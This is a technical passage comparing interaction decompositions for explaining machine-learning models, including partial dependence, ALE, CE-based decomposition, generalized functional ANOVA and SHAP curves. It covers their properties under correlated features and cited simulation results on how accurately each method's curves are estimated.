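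In return, two earlier uses of the terms still work when features are dependent. Dropping every term that contains gender leaves the prediction averaged over gender, and dividing each term equally among its features gives marginal Shapley values. The proper decomposition has neither property. In the three-feature example, dividing each of its terms equally gives x3 a score that averages x3 among cases with the same x3, instead of the 2·x3/3 from marginal Shapley values.

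The choice depends on how the terms will be used. Marginal identification suits combining them into PD curves or Shapley values, but the proper decomposition is better for reading each term separately. A plot titled "interaction of x1 and x3" should not show a straight line in x3.

### Differences from a representative value

The earlier method that measures how predictions differ from those at a representative value, here called c1, also meets all six requirements. Iwasawa and Matsumori call it the CE-based decomposition. Before centring, its curve for x1 is

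CE_1(x1) = E[f(x1, X_rest) − f(c1, X_rest) | X1 = x1].

For a pair of features, the method takes the cases that share both values and averages the difference f(x1, x2) − f(c1, x2) − f(x1, c2) + f(c1, c2), leaving the other features as they are. It then subtracts the lower-order terms of the result.

For x1 + x2, the difference is x1 − c1 for every case, so the method recovers the correct main effect. For x1·x2, the average difference is r·x1·(x1 − c1). With c1 = 0, centring gives r·(x1² − 1), the same as the conditional mean. The proper PD-based decomposition, ALE and the CE-based decomposition all meet the six requirements, but they therefore give main effects of 0, r/2 and r times (x1² − 1), respectively.

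The result also depends on the representative value c1. With c1 = 1, the main effect becomes r·(x1² − 1) − r·x1, which is no longer symmetrical around zero. Centring removes any effect of c1 when the features are independent, but the choice of c1 can affect the explanation when they are correlated.

The CE-based decomposition can also require predictions for unrealistic cases. At r = 0.9, a case with x1 = 2 typically has x2 of about 1.8. Resetting x1 to 0 while leaving x2 at 1.8 puts x2 about four standard deviations from its mean for cases with x1 = 0. ALE only moves x1 to the edges of a narrow interval, so it mostly avoids such combinations.

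### Does generalized functional ANOVA recover additive functions?

Iwasawa and Matsumori claim that generalized functional ANOVA does not guarantee additive recovery and is therefore not an interaction decomposition. They cite a passage by Apley instead of giving a proof, and the claim appears to be mistaken.

We can test it on f = x1 + x2, where both features have mean zero and are correlated. The natural decomposition has a constant of 0, main effects x1 and x2, and an interaction of 0. These terms add up to f, the main effects average zero, and an interaction of zero is uncorrelated with everything. The two main effects are correlated, but the method requires two terms to be uncorrelated only when the features of one are a subset of the features of the other. This decomposition therefore meets all the method's conditions, and if it is the only one that does, the method must return it.

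For two features, uniqueness has a short proof:

1. Suppose two decompositions of the same function meet the conditions. Both have the mean prediction as their constant.
2. Let u1, u2 and u12 be the differences between their other terms. Since both decompositions add up to f, u12 = −(u1 + u2).
3. The interaction difference u12 is uncorrelated with every function of x1 alone or x2 alone, so it is uncorrelated with u1 + u2. But u1 + u2 is −u12, so u12 has zero variance and must be zero.
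4. That leaves u1 = −u2 in every case. A function of x1 can always equal a function of x2 only if both are constant or the features are exactly linked.

Jointly normal features with a correlation strictly between −1 and 1 have no such link, so the argument covers the examples above. Ferrere and colleagues restate a uniqueness theorem that holds for any number of features, provided their range is box-shaped and their joint density lies between two positive bounds. Under those assumptions, any sum of one-feature functions is its own decomposition once we centre the parts.

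Apley raises a different objection, that a decomposition with uncorrelated main effects cannot return x1 and x2 when these are correlated. This is true, but it doesn't apply to generalized functional ANOVA, which Hooker proposed in 2007. In the same passage, Apley describes the terms of that method as uncorrelated only when one set of features contains the other. Iwasawa and Matsumori give a numerical counterexample in which x1 + x2 has a main effect of 2·x1, but it uses the conditional-mean formula.

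Uniqueness also gives the rest of the requirements. A function of only some features has a valid decomposition that uses only those features, so this must be its decomposition in the full model, and P2 and P3 follow. A term extracted from f already meets the conditions by itself with every other term set to zero, which gives P4 and P5. P1 is part of the definition, and P6 holds by the argument given earlier. Generalized functional ANOVA is therefore an interaction decomposition after all, with two qualifications:

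- The method must weight cases by the features' own joint distribution. Iwasawa and Matsumori note that Hooker's version starts from uniform features and adds weights, and they decline to compare it directly with their own framework. With other weights, additive recovery still holds up to constants, but P6 can fail.
- The uniqueness theorem concerns functions with finite variance, whereas Iwasawa and Matsumori's framework uses bounded functions.

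Ferrere and colleagues also applied their estimator to neural additive models, which are networks built as sums of one-feature functions. On three real datasets, the estimated main effects alone reproduced 94%, 100% and 100% of the variance of the predictions. An exact calculation would give 100% each time.

Apley also makes a stronger, practical objection. Hooker's method requires an estimate of the joint density, which is hard to get with many features, and it must solve for all the terms at once, whereas ALE can compute one curve at a time. The newer estimator reduces the first problem because it needs densities only for the sets of features it reports. On six datasets with between 8 and 81 features, it reproduced at least 85% of the variance of every model's predictions using main effects and, where needed, pairwise effects.

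### Models that agree on the data

Two models can make the same prediction for every case that occurs but differ on cases that don't. Asashiba and colleagues call a decomposition method pragmatically stable if it gives such models the same decomposition.

When the features are independent, P6 guarantees this property. PD then averages over feature combinations that are as typical as the data, so two models that agree on the data have the same PDs. Under P6, every term is computed by adding and subtracting PDs, so the terms are also the same. An anchored decomposition can lack the property even when the features are independent. If x2 is continuous, a model's output could change only where x2 is exactly 1/2, which has probability zero, but a decomposition anchored at 1/2 would still change.

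When features are dependent, pragmatic stability can conflict with additive recovery. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal. The models f = x1 and f = x2 then give the same output for every input that can occur, so pragmatic stability requires them to have the same decomposition. But additive recovery requires the whole effect to be assigned to x1 in the first model and to x2 in the second. Therefore, no interaction decomposition can be pragmatically stable under every distribution.

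Maximum interpretation decomposition does not satisfy additive recovery here. When several decompositions fit equally well, it uses the one with the smallest squared terms, so each feature gets half of the effect in both models. This is another form of the dispute over whether explanations should be true to the model or true to the data.

Asashiba and colleagues illustrate pragmatic stability with a simulation design borrowed from Apley. Each feature is a shared uniform random number between 0 and 1 plus its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, so the two features have a correlation of about 0.97. The outcome is x1 + x2² plus noise. They trained a small neural network on 200 observations, repeated this 50 times, and plotted the main effects from PD, ALE and maximum interpretation decomposition.

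The networks matched the true function where x1 and x2 were nearly equal, but not necessarily elsewhere. The partial dependence curves diverged from the true effects, while the curves from the other two methods stayed close to them in all 50 trials.

PD also satisfies additive recovery, so it would have returned the correct curves if the networks had learned x1 + x2² everywhere. The divergence must therefore come from how the networks behave away from the data, and in that sense the PD curves describe the networks correctly. An analyst should ignore that behaviour when trying to learn about the process behind the data, but not when planning to use the network on new combinations of features.

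The evidence is also limited because Asashiba and colleagues judged the curves by eye, without numerical measures of error. The true function also has no interactions, which favours an additive method.

### How well the curves reproduce a model

Selbæk and Hammer compared explanations on many more models, using 13 real datasets and 9 synthetic designs. On each, they trained random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which make smooth predictions in this setup. They measured how much of the variance in each model's predictions the summed curves reproduced on held-out data. To get curves from SHAP, they averaged the scores of cases with similar feature values.

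On the five synthetic designs with independent features, SHAP's share was always slightly lower than PD's, by 0.005 on average, and the study found no detectable difference between SHAP and ALE. Theory predicts this, since both methods estimate the same curve in this case and computing it from individual scores only adds noise.

On the real datasets, SHAP reproduced 80% of the variance on average, compared with 71% for ALE and 70% for PD. SHAP beat PD on 12 of the 13 datasets. In 48% of the comparisons on real data, another explanation's sum beat the PD sum. If the features were independent, only estimation error could cause this.

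The product x1·x2 suggests one reason for SHAP's lead. When the features have correlation r, the marginal Shapley value of x1 is (x1·x2 − r)/2. Averaging it over cases with the same x1 gives (r/2)·(x1² − 1), which is exactly the ALE curve. At r = 0.5, the sum of the curves for x1 and x2 explains 55% of the variance, while PD explains none. The scores use marginal averages, but averaging them by feature value adds information about how the features vary together.

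Selbæk and Hammer tested whether this averaging alone could explain SHAP's lead. They applied it directly to the model's predictions, which gives conditional-mean curves. Such curves count shared effects repeatedly, so Selbæk and Hammer used regression to fit a multiplier for each curve, and did the same for the other methods. The conditional-mean curves reproduced 0.78 of the variance, compared with 0.81 for both PD and ALE and 0.82 for SHAP, so averaging alone does not explain SHAP's lead.

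ALE's similarity to PD on real data is more surprising, since ALE is meant to handle dependent features better. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that dependence helps ALE but interactions hurt it, and that the two effects roughly cancel. They did not test this, although their synthetic designs could separate the two factors.

They did use those designs to study the multipliers. As shown earlier, rescaling the PD curves should not help when the features are independent. The table shows the relative improvement in the variance reproduced by the PD curves.

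| Correlation between features | Boosted trees | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (five designs) | −0.1% to 0.3% | −0.3% to 0.3% | −4.1% to −1.5% | −0.4% to 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.4% | 2.4% | 0.9% | 2.0% |
| 0.6 | 4.8% | 18% | 4.1% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 59% | 3.9% | 38% |

At a correlation of 0.85, the unadjusted PD curves reproduced about 0.9 of the variance of the tree-based models, but only 0.54 of the neural network's and 0.62 of the support vector machine's. Selbæk and Hammer offer a plausible but untested explanation, which is that trees can only output values they learned from the data, whereas smooth models can extrapolate to extreme values.

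They propose the improvement as a simple check for dependence, but it can miss cases. For x1·x2 with normal features, the PD curves are flat at any correlation, and rescaling a flat curve has no effect. So the improvement would be zero at r = 0.5, even though other curves could explain 64% of the variance.

The averages on real data may also overstate how well PD performs. Selbæk and Hammer excluded one dataset because the PD curves for the support vector machine trained on it did far worse than predicting the mean and dominated every average. They acknowledge that this removed evidence for their argument about dependence.

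### How closely estimated curves agree

A PD plot and an ALE plot can differ because the exact curves differ or because the estimates are inaccurate. Heiß and colleagues measured this inaccuracy by comparing each estimated curve with the exact curve that the same method gives for the true function.

One of their simulations is close to the product example. The true function is x1 + x2²/2 + x1·x2, where x1 and x2 are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9. The exact PD of x1 is a straight line, and the exact ALE is that line plus 0.45·(x1² − 1). The mean squared difference between the two is 0.405.

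The estimation error depended strongly on the model. With 1,250 rows, a fifth of them held out to estimate the curves, well-tuned boosted trees gave a mean squared error of 0.30 for the PD of x1 and 0.05 for its ALE. With 10,000 rows, the errors fell to 0.18 and 0.005. Most of PD's error was bias, so more data reduced it only slowly.

The second kind of model was a sum of smooth curves and smooth two-feature surfaces, which can represent the true function exactly. With 1,250 rows, its errors were 0.009 for PD and 0.015 for ALE. PD can therefore be accurate even at a correlation of 0.9 if the model extrapolates correctly, which the trees did not. This is consistent with the finding that PD curves reproduce tree-based models well. Those curves can describe the trees' predictions on the data and still differ from the PD of the true function, which also depends on feature combinations absent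 from the trees' training data.

Another simulation has seven independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1. The exact PD and ALE curves of any model are then the same once centred, so any gap between the plots is estimation error. Heiß and colleagues did not measure this gap, but we can bound it using their results for the first feature. They kept each trained model fixed and estimated its curves repeatedly from new data. For tuned boosted trees and 1,250 rows, the typical error was about 0.03 for PD and 0.10 for ALE. The typical gap must lie between the difference and the sum of these errors, so it is between 0.08 and 0.13. That is at most 2% of the true curve's range, which is about 7.

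With only the 250 held-out rows, the typical gap rises to between 0.2 and 0.3. The increase comes mostly from ALE, because the study used about a hundred intervals, leaving two or three rows in each. When the researchers estimated the curves directly from the true function instead of a model, PD's squared error for this feature fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of rows. For a feature without interactions, ALE's error became negligible only once there were at least as many rows as intervals.

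Overfitting makes the disagreement much larger. For boosted trees deliberately tuned to overfit, the same calculation gives a typical gap of 0.7 to 0.8 with 1,250 rows and 1.7 to 1.9 with 250 rows. The larger gap is about a quarter of the curve's range. An analyst comparing two such plots might wrongly conclude that the features are dependent or that one of the methods violates P6.
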